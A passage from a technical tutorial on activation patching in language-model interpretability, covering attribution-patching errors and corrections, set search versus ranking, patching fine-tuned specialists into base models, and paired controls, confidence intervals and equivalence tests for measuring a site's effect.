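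In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) deal with this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from there on. They also found that attribution patching misses sites whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. For example, a site may raise the score by 2.0 along one route and lower it by 1.5 along another, for a real effect of 0.5. If the estimates for the two routes are 1.7 and −1.7, the site's estimated effect is zero. To reduce such misses, they switch off random parts of the backward pass, so that the two routes don't always cancel. They then patch random groups of low-scoring sites to check for any they still missed.

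### The 2026 diagnosis and correction

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of attribution patching's error comes from the network after the patched site rather than from the patched component itself. In three model families, they compared the curvature of the final score with the curvature of the component's own activation function. The final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors above 750%.

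Their correction adds the second-order term of the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which can be computed without building the full Hessian $H$. When $\delta$ is large, they split the patch into several equal steps and apply the correction at each. In the attention example, where the true change is −0.995, applying the correction once improves the estimate only from −0.03 to −0.21, while applying it over five steps gives −0.99.

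They tested the correction by its average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, range of years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
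| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, range of years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of the error on the Mary and John task but only 8% on factual recall, where the estimates remain poor. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

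Errors of this size can change a ranking. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, part of the known Mary and John circuit, ranks 7th among 144 heads by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang decide which estimates need correcting by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. By their count, the one-step correction takes two backward passes for every head and prompt, and the five-step version takes ten. Computing the ratio also requires the second term. An exact patch of one head takes a single forward pass, so patching the doubtful heads directly seems to take less compute and give more accurate results.

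### Ranking single sites or searching for sets

Researchers who want several sites usually score each one alone and keep the top few, but this can produce a poor set even when the scores are exact. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits by their average distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect match. On the Mary and John task, circuits built from exact edge patches scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the best gradient method scored 0.01 and random circuits scored 0.72. One possible reason is that they used fewer prompts for the exact method because it was so slow. Another is that the method tests each edge alone, although the circuit combines many.

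*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a simple case in which single-site scores mislead. Site $u$ feeds only site $v$, and $v$ feeds only the score $z$. Each site passes its value on unchanged, and the donor's values for $u$ and $v$ are both higher by 1.

- Patching $u$ alone raises $v$, and therefore $z$, by 1.
- Patching $v$ alone raises $z$ by 1.
- Patching both also raises $z$ by 1, because the patch on $v$ overwrites what $u$ sent.

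The single-site scores of $u$ and $v$ add up to 2, but patching both raises the score by only 1, so the sum counts one effect twice. Suppose a third site, $w$, raises the score by 0.8 through a separate route. Choosing the two sites with the highest individual scores gives $u$ and $v$, for a total effect of 1, while patching $w$ with either of them gives 1.8.

Greedy search avoids this mistake. It keeps the best single site, tests each remaining site together with those already kept, adds the best one and repeats. Exhaustive search tests every possible set. Choosing five of the 1,056 heads and MLP blocks in the example model takes 1,056 patched runs per prompt with ranking, 5,270 with greedy search and about 11 trillion with exhaustive search.

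Greedy search can miss both sites in an AND case, because neither has an effect alone. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) prove that greedy search reaches at least a fraction $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible effect, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If each site adds less as the set grows, $\gamma$ is 1 and the fraction is 63%. The proof assumes that adding a site never lowers the effect. In their experiments, they optimised a related score, which sometimes fell when a site was added.

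They compared greedy search with ranking in Pythia-410M by varying how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and looking for the heads that pass this difference on to the answer. Their score combines how much of the effect disappears when they zero the heads with how much returns when they patch them. Greedy sets scored 1% to 11% higher than ranked sets of the same size across four orderings of the symbols. The comparison is biased towards greedy search, which optimised the combined score, while the ranking used only recovery in one direction.

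### Patching a fine-tuned model into its base

*Specialist Mediators*, published in November 2026, applies these searches to the difference between a base model and a specialist, which is the same model after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of examples. Asiaee runs both models on the same prompt and copies activations from the specialist, the donor, into the base model. Recovery is the share of the specialist's gain over the base model that the patch reproduces. If fine-tuning had changed only a few components, patching all of them would reproduce the specialist exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so experiments are needed to find out how few components are enough.

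#### Tests with a known answer

Asiaee first built small transformers with 16 heads that sort sequences into four classes. The base model learned to read the class from three positions. The specialist was a copy in which only three heads were trained further, on data where the class had to be read from three other positions. A search should therefore pick those three heads.

In a second version, Asiaee added noise to the weights of the other heads. In a third version, three decoy heads copied the planted ones but had their outputs scaled down to 5%, so their activations changed a lot while their effect stayed small. The table shows the overlap between chosen and planted heads, averaged over five models. The overlap is 1 if all three chosen heads are right, 0.5 if two are and 0.2 if one is.

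| Selection method | Planted heads only | Added noise | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attribution patching | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Ranking by single patches | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Size of the activation change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Greedy search did as well as testing all 560 possible sets. Its lead over single patches is uncertain because there were only five models, and the standard errors in the decoy test are 0.12 and 0.16. Exhaustive search always finds the set with the highest measured recovery, yet it still missed some planted heads, so the best-scoring set isn't always the set that training changed. The patches also missed part of the change because they replaced each head's activation before its final output step. The best three heads recovered only 71% of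 the gain.

Choosing the heads whose activations changed most worked perfectly only when there were no decoys. In a similar test on a linear network with 20 nodes, greedy search found all the planted nodes in every version. When decoys were added, the overlap between the planted nodes and the nodes whose activations changed most fell to 0.39.

#### Tests on language models

Asiaee then fine-tuned Pythia-410M separately on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA), with 1,024 examples and three training runs for each. The score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer, including the end-of-text token. Asiaee ranked the model's 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks by patching each one alone on 500 examples, then measured the recovery of the top-ranked sets on 500 others. The larger Pythia-1.4B had one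 training run and 256 examples for ranking.

| Model and task | Gain in log-probability per token | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, GSM8K | 1.21 | 22% | 34% | 69% |
| Pythia-410M, MMLU | 3.82 | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| Pythia-410M, PubMedQA | 8.38 | 92% | 103% | 102% |
| Pythia-1.4B, PubMedQA | 5.31 | 76% | 94% | 107% |

Five of 408 components recover more than 90% of the gain on MMLU and PubMedQA. Recovery can exceed 100% because the patched model sometimes scores slightly better than the specialist. In Pythia-1.4B, patching the five components with the largest activation changes lowered the score below the base model's (−71% recovery), while patching five random ones recovered 4%.

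Asiaee scored the components in groups to save time, but this left out some effects that pass through other components in the same group. Patching each component individually and exactly changed the top five somewhat, and the recovery from the top five became 97% on MMLU, 98% on PubMedQA, 42% on GSM8K and 88% in the larger model. Most of these components were MLP blocks.

In Pythia-410M, learning to end the text after the answer accounts for 89% of the gain on MMLU and about 62% on PubMedQA. The MMLU specialist answers 23.9% of questions correctly, no better than guessing among four options, and the PubMedQA specialist answers "yes" 99.7% of the time. So the five components mainly carry the answer format and a bias towards answering "yes", rather than medical or general knowledge. On GSM8K, where ending the text accounts for only 6% of the gain, the improvement is spread over many more components.

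#### Does the best place to patch make the best place to train?

If a few components carry the specialist's gain, training only those parts of the base model might be enough to reproduce it. Asiaee tested this with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while the original model stays fixed. Asiaee compared five ways of placing the adapters: in the layers with the highest-ranked heads, in random layers, in the layers whose weights had changed most during full fine-tuning, in layers chosen by a simple activation measure, and in all layers with fewer weights in each. The comparison was repeated at nine sizes, from 393,216 to 4,718,592 trainable weights, and at each size all five placements had exactly the same number.

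Patching was a poor guide to where to place adapters. On GSM8K, the layers it picked gave the highest average loss of the five methods (1.310), compared with 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for adapters in all layers. On MMLU and PubMedQA, its layers gave the lowest average loss, but the margin was smaller than the variation between training runs. The test may understate the value of patching, because Asiaee chose the layers by their heads even though MLP blocks ranked highest. Still, a good site for patching can be a poor one for an adapter, because a patch supplies the finished activation, while an adapter has to learn to produce it.

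### How many candidates each search compares

A search that takes little compute can still compare many candidates. Attribution patching can score all 1,592,881 edges of the example model with two forward passes and one backward pass, but the top edge is still selected from all of them. Candidates left off a shortlist also count as compared. Li and colleagues ran their greedy search on at most 48 heads, but they had chosen those from all 384. Searching for sets adds comparisons. A greedy search for a set of five heads or MLP blocks in the example model compares 5,270 sets.

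The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them scores well by luck. Li and colleagues calculate a margin of error that holds for all $N$ heads at once with probability $1 - p$:

$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent prompt pairs and $\nu$ describes how much a head's score varies between them. With $p$ = 0.05, the margin for 1,024 heads is 1.7 times the margin for a single head chosen in advance. If the same formula applied to the scores of all 1,592,881 edges, the margin would be 2.2 times the single-head margin.

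## Measuring a site's advantage over a control on the same prompts

Suppose a researcher chooses one site before looking at any of the prompts they will use to measure its effect. They then only have to determine how large the effect is and what to compare it with.

A patch can restore the right answer for reasons that have little to do with the information it carries, so a high recovery is not enough to trust a site. In the Mary and John example, a patch that only makes the two names' logits equal gives a recovery of 0.5, so patching a site with a recovery of 0.6 may do little more than disrupt the model. To test for this, the researcher applies a second, less informative patch to the same prompts and subtracts its recovery from the first patch's.

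### The paired advantage

Let $R_i(\text{site})$ be the recovery on prompt $i$ when the researcher patches the chosen site, and $R_i(\text{control})$ the recovery on the same prompt under the control. The difference on that prompt and its mean over $n$ prompts are

$$D_i = R_i(\text{site}) - R_i(\text{control}), \qquad \bar D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i$$

The mean $\bar D$ estimates the paired advantage. If the control works on the same corrupted prompt, both recoveries share their clean and corrupted runs, so the corrupted score cancels:

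$$D_i = \frac{s_{\text{site}} - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The gap is still the denominator, so a prompt with a tiny gap can dominate the average, as it can for a single recovery. Dividing the mean numerator by the mean gap avoids this in both cases.

Using the same prompts for both patches matters because some prompts are easy to restore and others are hard, whatever the patch. Five made-up prompts show the effect:

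| Prompt | Site | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The recoveries vary widely, but the site beats the control by nearly the same amount each time. The general formula for the variance of the mean difference is

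$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_C^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_C}{n}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of the two recoveries and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across prompts. If the researcher had tested the site on one set of prompts and the control on another, the term with $\rho$ would be missing.

With 50 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.40 for both the site and the control, and a correlation of 0.7 between them, the variance of a single difference is 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.096. The standard error of the mean difference is therefore √(0.096 / 50) = 0.044, and the half-width of the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or 0.086. If the site and the control were instead tested on separate sets of 50 prompts, the standard error would be √(0.32 / 50) = 0.08 and the half-width 0.157. A measured advantage of 0.12 would then have an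 interval from 0.03 to 0.21 in the paired design and from −0.04 to 0.28 in the unpaired one. The unpaired design would need about 167 prompts in each set to match the paired design's precision.

Both designs need 100 patched runs, but the paired one needs fewer clean and corrupted runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparing two language models on a benchmark, where the same formula applies, and suggests reporting the correlation next to the difference.

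Pairing helps less when the control restores almost none of the behaviour. If the control's recoveries stay close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the half-width in the example is 0.102 with pairing and 0.112 without. Pairing is most useful when the control restores some of the behaviour on some prompts.

### What each control tests

"Better than a control" means little until the control is named, because each one removes a different explanation for the recovery.

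| Control | Explanation that a clear advantage makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| The clean run's activation, patched at another layer | Patching at almost any depth would work |
| The clean run's activation, patched at a random site of the same type | A typical head or block would work |
| A random vector of matched size, at the same site | Any disturbance of that size would work |
| A zero vector, at the same site | Removing the corrupted activation is enough |
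| A clean activation from another prompt, at the same site | Any clean run supplies what is needed |
| The same patch on prompts that lack the behaviour | The patch changes most outputs, whatever the prompt |

The first two controls patch a different site with activations from the same donor run. A neighbouring layer is hard to beat because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vectors before and after it are similar. An advantage near zero over the next layer is normal and doesn't make the site unimportant. A distant layer is easier to beat, so the researcher should choose the distance in advance.

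A random head is an even weaker control, since most heads have little effect on any one task. The comparison is fairer if the random sites match the chosen ones in number, position and depth. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares a set of heads with a random set of the same size from outside the circuit, patched at the same positions.

Kadu and colleagues measured how much changing one head alters the effect of patching a later one, using heads from the published Mary and John circuit. For controls, they replaced the earlier heads, in layers 7 and 8, with heads in layers 0 to 3 that have no known role in the task. Even a clear difference could therefore have reflected the heads' depth as well as their role. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the measurement also exceeded ten times the computer's rounding noise in all 281 runs with published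 heads but in only 111 of 268 runs with control heads. Kadu and colleagues therefore left the comparison unresolved.

The next three controls keep the site and change the donor. A random vector needs the right size, because a very small one would change little and a very large one could overwhelm everything else in the stream. Chlon and colleagues gave theirs the same norm (length) as the component it replaced. A related control uses random directions. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed one direction from a model's activations while it judged whether code was vulnerable. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, which is less impressive given that removing each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11.

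Patching in zeros tests whether erasing the corrupted run's activations is enough to produce the effect. But zeros can push activations outside their normal range, as *reward-lens* warns, so a site may beat this control only because the zeros disrupt the model.

An activation from another clean prompt is the most natural donor control, and its result depends on what the site encodes. Suppose the researcher patches the Mary and John prompt with an activation from a clean prompt about Alice and Bob. This foreign donor should fail if the site holds the name "Mary", but should work as well as the right donor if the site holds something like "copy the first name". A small advantage over the control would then tell the researcher what the site encodes, and wouldn't be a reason to dismiss the site. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* applies this idea with a donor prompt that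 follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, so any recovery must come from content that doesn't depend on the tokens.

The last control applies the same patch to different prompts. If a misleading sentence flips the model's answer on some problems but not on others, the researcher can also patch the problems where the answer stayed correct. If patching a site makes many of those answers wrong, the site has a general effect on the output. Recovery is undefined on these prompts because there is no gap to close, so the researcher has to compare raw changes in the score. The two sets contain different prompts, so the unpaired formula applies unless the researcher matches them one to one.

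### Donor controls on misled maths problems

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, ran most of these donor controls side by side. The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Tai added misleading text that flips the model's final answer, either worked examples with wrong answers or a riddle embedded in the question. The study included only problems that the model solved normally but got wrong with the added text.

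The patch replaced the residual stream at one layer while the model produced the first token of its response. The model then wrote the rest as usual. Each problem was scored as recovered or not, depending on whether the final number was right. Without a patch, the score is zero by construction. The layers were chosen in an earlier sweep, and Tai states that the riddle problems below were separate from those used in that sweep.

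| Case | Problems | Clean donor | Random donor | Zeros | Another layer of the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, riddle | 100 | 45% | 42.3% | 31% | 50% |
| Llama3, wrong examples | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, riddle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong examples | 22 | 45.5% | 36.4–50.0% | 40.9% | 13.6% |

In the Llama3 riddle case, patching in a clean activation repairs 45 problems in 100, but random vectors with the same spread of values repair nearly as many. The clean activation's paired advantage is +2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.7 to +12.0. Most of the recovery seems to come from disturbing the misled computation at the right moment, after which the model solves the problem on its own. Without the control, the repairs would have suggested that the layer carries the model's undisturbed view of the problem.

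With wrong examples, the same model gives a different result. The clean donor recovers 70% and the random donor 52%, an advantage of +18 points with an interval from +8 to +28. Even here, the random donor achieves about three quarters of the clean donor's recovery without any information from the clean run.

This second result comes from a single random seed, and Tai warns that another seed could make the interval reach zero. In the Llama3 riddle case, three seeds gave between 40% and 45%. If results vary as little across seeds with wrong examples, the advantage should remain, but nobody knows whether they do.

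In the other columns, zeros do worse than random vectors in both riddle cases. In the Llama3 riddle case, an activation from another layer of the clean run works at least as well as the one from the matching layer, but with wrong examples it recovers only 12%. Even within one model, a layer's ability to undo an error can depend on the donor in one setting and hardly at all in another.

In the Qwen2.5 riddle case, Tai also tried patching in clean activations from other problems. On 30 problems, activations from the same problem recovered 60% and activations from a different problem recovered 43%. In a test on 31 problems, one fixed activation used for all of them recovered 55%, compared with 61% for activations from the same problem, 39% for random vectors and 16% for zeros. These percentages are rough because the samples are small and the layer was chosen on the 30 problems. They suggest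 that part of the information in the patch is common to many clean runs, perhaps a general state of "solving a maths problem".

### Intervals for the advantage

The simplest interval is the mean of the differences $D_1, \ldots, D_n$, treated as one sample, plus or minus its standard error times a multiplier from the t distribution. The t distribution accounts for the standard deviation being estimated. For 50 prompts, the multiplier is 2.01 instead of 1.96, and the half-width in the example becomes 0.088.

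The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The researcher draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the mean difference. The researcher repeats this several thousand times (Tai used 5,000) and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. Each draw has to keep a prompt's two recoveries together, or the interval loses the benefit of pairing. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages of many observations. It is more useful for a ratio of means, because the researcher can recompute the ratio in every draw.

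Neither the t interval nor the bootstrap works well on very small samples, and both are safer with several hundred prompts than with 30. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated yes/no benchmark results with known true values. For the accuracy of one model on 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. In paired comparisons with few questions, every method they tried except the Bayesian ones fell well short of 95% coverage.

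#### Random donors add noise of their own

With a random donor, part of the variation in $D_i$ comes from the prompt and part from the draw of the vector. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the same two parts for language models that give varying answers to one question. Averaging several draws per prompt reduces only the part from the vector. Suppose that the random vector accounts for 0.060 of the variance of 0.096 in the running example. Averaging five vectors per prompt cuts that part to 0.012 and the total to 0.048, so the half-width falls from 0.086 to 0.061. More draws can't bring the half-width below 0.053, because the other 0.036 of the variance comes from the prompts.

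Averaging repeated answers to each question can help more than pairing. In Wang's example with 164 programming questions, the smallest statistically significant difference between two models is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated answers.

This calculation assumes a fresh random vector for every prompt. If the researcher inserts the same vector into all 50, any effect peculiar to that vector shifts every difference in the same direction, and adding prompts will not average it out. A bootstrap over prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because every resample contains the same vector. When Tai had several seeds, the bootstrap resampled the seeds as well as the problems.

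#### Prompts that share a template

Prompts from one template tend to give similar differences, which makes the usual standard error too small. Let each template supply $m$ prompts, and let $r$ be the correlation between the differences of two prompts from one template. The variance of the mean is then larger than the simple formula gives by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

This factor, the design effect, follows from Miller's formula for clustered questions, which sums the products of all pairs of deviations within a cluster. With 50 prompts in 10 templates and $r$ = 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 50 prompts give about as much precision as 23 independent ones.

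Generating more prompts from the same templates helps little. A thousand prompts from those 10 templates give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 10 / 0.3 = 33.3. Fifty templates with one prompt each would do better.

Miller calculated standard errors for real models on a benchmark of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while clustering the translations of each question gave 1.62.

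The bootstrap can account for templates if the researcher resamples whole templates, keeping each template's prompts together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that each appear in several paraphrases. But ten templates are few, and Flynn and Peters (2004) point out in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* that one common way of adapting the bootstrap to clusters is valid only when there are many clusters.

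When templates are the same size, a simpler option is to average the differences within each template and calculate a t interval from the ten averages, using a multiplier of 2.26. In the running example, this gives a half-width of 0.147. Resampling the ten templates would give about 0.12, which is probably too narrow. The t interval is almost as wide as the unpaired interval that ignored templates. A medical statistics paper, *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, uses the same kind of correction for small numbers of clusters.

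The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Kadu and colleagues advise researchers to choose heads, prompts or templates to suit the study's design. In their replication, they summarised the results from three prompts for each of eight templates and counted each template as one observation.

#### Yes/no outcomes

When a patch either restores the answer or doesn't, each prompt falls into one of four groups. The following split would produce Tai's figures for Llama3 with wrong examples:

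| | Random donor succeeds | Random donor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean donor succeeds | 46 | 24 |
| Clean donor fails | 6 | 24 |

Only the 30 discordant pairs, where one donor succeeds and the other fails, show which donor is better. The advantage is (24 − 6) / 100, or 18 points. With $b$ pairs in favour of the site and $c$ against it, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)}$$

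which is 5.2 points here. The resulting interval runs from +8 to +28, as Tai's bootstrap interval does. Two separate samples of 100 with the same success rates would give an interval from +5 to +31.

Pairing helped less in the Qwen2.5 riddle case. Tai's interval for the clean donor's advantage runs from −15 to +11, about as wide as separate samples would give. The clean and random donors repaired almost the same number of problems, but the two sets of problems were apparently largely unrelated.

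The McNemar test uses the discordant pairs directly. If neither donor is better, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 then has a probability of 0.0014. This exact version of the test is overly cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version, which counts the observed split at half its probability and gives 0.0009 here.

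### When the interval contains zero

With an interval such as −6.7 to +12.0, the data are compatible with no difference between clean and random donors, but they don't prove that the two work equally well. An advantage of 10 points also lies inside the interval, although it fits the data less well than zero does. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating such a result as proof of no difference one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. A result can miss significance because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one.

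In two of Tai's cases, the advantage over random donors is nearly the same, at +2.7 points in the Llama3 riddle case and +3.0 in the Qwen2.5 case with wrong examples, and both intervals contain zero. The Llama3 interval, based on 100 problems, runs from −6.7 to +12.0, which excludes an advantage of 20 points. The Qwen2.5 interval, based on 22 problems, runs from −18.2 to +27.3, so an advantage that large remains possible.

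No test can show that a site's advantage over a control is exactly zero, but a test can show that the advantage is too small to matter. The researcher has to decide beforehand how small that is by setting an equivalence margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases this margin on the smallest effect of interest and describes a standard procedure, the two one-sided tests. One tests whether the advantage is above the lower margin, and the other tests whether it is below the upper margin. The researcher concludes that the site and the control are practically equivalent only if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the advantage lies entirely inside the margins.

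Suppose the measured advantage in the running example is 0.02 and the margin is 0.10. With pairing, the 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, which is within ±0.10, so the site and the control are equivalent by this standard. The unpaired interval runs from −0.11 to 0.15, which is too wide to show whether they are equivalent.

Choosing the margin is the hard part, because patching has no outside reference for how large a difference matters. In medicine, patients can provide one. For example, in studies of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, patients call themselves slightly better once the difference reaches 9 millimetres, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*.

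Tai fixed a margin of 25 points before the controlled comparisons and concluded that the exact donor mattered little if the upper limit of the interval for the clean donor's advantage was below 25. This margin is lenient. In the Llama3 riddle case, the clean donor recovers 45%, so a true advantage of 24 points would still count as small despite being more than half of the whole effect. The actual upper limit is 12.0, so the conclusion also holds with a margin of 15 points, but not 10. Tai reports these alternatives, and readers can apply their own margin to any result reported with its interval.

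Kadu and colleagues preregistered two margins for how much one head's effect may change when another head changes, and the results for all eight templates fell within both. But they chose the margins after an exploratory analysis, and the absolute margin, 0.10 logits, was more than ten times the typical change they had already seen. They consider the relative margin, 1% of the range of the head's effect, more informative.

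A patched result that overlaps with the clean run needs to be interpreted as carefully as one that overlaps with a control. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts whose wrongly labelled examples override the obvious answer. Patching the attention outputs of three layers in Pythia-1B raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, which the paper describes as statistically indistinguishable from the 0.443 with correct labels. The interval for the recovery runs from 84.2% to 111.7%, which is strong evidence of a large effect, but the patch could still miss about 16% of the gap between the original and correctly labelled prompts.

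### Checking the results as they come in

An ordinary 95% interval is reliable when the number of prompts is fixed in advance. Researchers often run 50 prompts, look at the result and then decide whether to run more, and each look adds another chance of a false positive. If there is no difference between the site and the control, and the researcher tests at the 5% level at ten equally spaced points, the chance that at least one test is significant is about 19%.

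A confidence sequence removes this problem. It gives an interval for every sample size, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. The researcher can then check the interval after every prompt and stop whenever it is narrow enough or excludes zero.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies confidence sequences to patching and related experiments. The first step is to define the estimand, which is the average of a bounded score over stated populations of inputs and interventions. The choice of interventions can greatly change the result. In one test, Asiaee removed half of a layer's 512 units from a small image classifier and swapped some of the remaining values between images. With one pruning method, the reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9%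 when the chance was 50%. For a paired advantage, the choice of control is also part of the estimand.

Asiaee then compares two kinds of confidence sequence. The first uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the scores. It divides the permitted error $\delta$ (5% for a 95% sequence) among all sample sizes, giving $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ to size $n$. These shares add up to $\delta$. For scores between 0 and 1, the radius, or half-width, after $n$ observations is

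$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

After 2,000 observations, the width is 0.070. The same inequality would give 0.030 for a single planned look, so being able to look at any time more than doubles the width. Using paired differences doubles it again because they range from −1 to 1.

The second kind of interval is narrower when the scores vary little. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs it using a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a candidate value $m$ for the true mean. Each score $B_t$ multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)$, where the stake $\lambda_t$ is chosen from earlier results only. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A candidate is therefore rejected once the wealth from betting against it reaches 20, and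 the 95% interval consists of all the candidates not yet rejected.

For example, suppose every recovery is 0.97 and the stake is 0.5, the largest Asiaee allows. Each prompt then multiplies the wealth against the candidate value 0.5 by 1.235, so the wealth passes 20 after 15 prompts. The factor is only 1.035 against the candidate value 0.90, and passing 20 takes 88 prompts.

The choice between Hoeffding's inequality and betting can decide a comparison. Asiaee compared two ways of shrinking the image classifier, merging units and removing random ones, on the same inputs and swaps. The paired difference was −0.033. The negative sign presumably means that merging disagreed less with the original network, since merging was the more faithful method in Asiaee's other results. Hoeffding's inequality gave a radius of 0.067, so its interval runs from −0.100 to 0.034 and includes zero. Betting gave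 a radius of 0.016, so its interval runs from −0.049 to −0.017 and excludes zero. Both intervals are valid, but a researcher should choose which to use before seeing the results.

On the Mary and John task, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small and counted the prompt pairs needed to establish that the mean recovery is at least 0.90 or 0.95:

| Heads restored | Mean recovery | 0.90, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.95, betting |
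|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

For all 13 heads, betting needs 102 pairs and Hoeffding's inequality needs 1,875. No circuit reached 0.95 within 2,000 pairs under Hoeffding. Betting saves many pairs here because the recoveries are high and vary little, so it would save fewer at a site with a moderate, variable effect.

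These sample sizes are for a recovery, not an advantage. The experiment has no control, so the table doesn't show how 13 random heads or a random donor would have scored. Asiaee recommends the paired version for comparing two sets of components, and the same calculation works for a site and its control if you rescale the differences to between 0 and 1.

The method also requires bounded scores, so Asiaee clips each recovery to that range, which introduces bias. A yes/no score like Tai's needs no clipping. A confidence sequence accounts for repeated checks of the results, but not for prompts that share a template. If prompts from one template resemble each other, the researcher should use one average per template, so 102 observations would require 102 templates, which is much more demanding than 102 prompts.

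Asiaee checked the guarantee with simulations on the image classifier. Each of 500 runs looked at the interval after every 10 observations and stopped as soon as it excluded a preset value, which is about the harshest use a researcher could make of it. The share of betting intervals that contained the true value was as follows:

| Promised coverage | Measured coverage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
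| 99% | 99.2% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 93.0% | 1.1 |

Asiaee's main text reports coverage between 0.930 and 1.000 and describes it as always at or above the promised level. The 0.930 is for the 90% intervals, so it exceeds their target, though it would fall short for the 95% intervals used everywhere else in the paper. The Hoeffding intervals contained the true value in every run, which shows that they are wider than necessary.

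## Why the best of many sites looks better than it is

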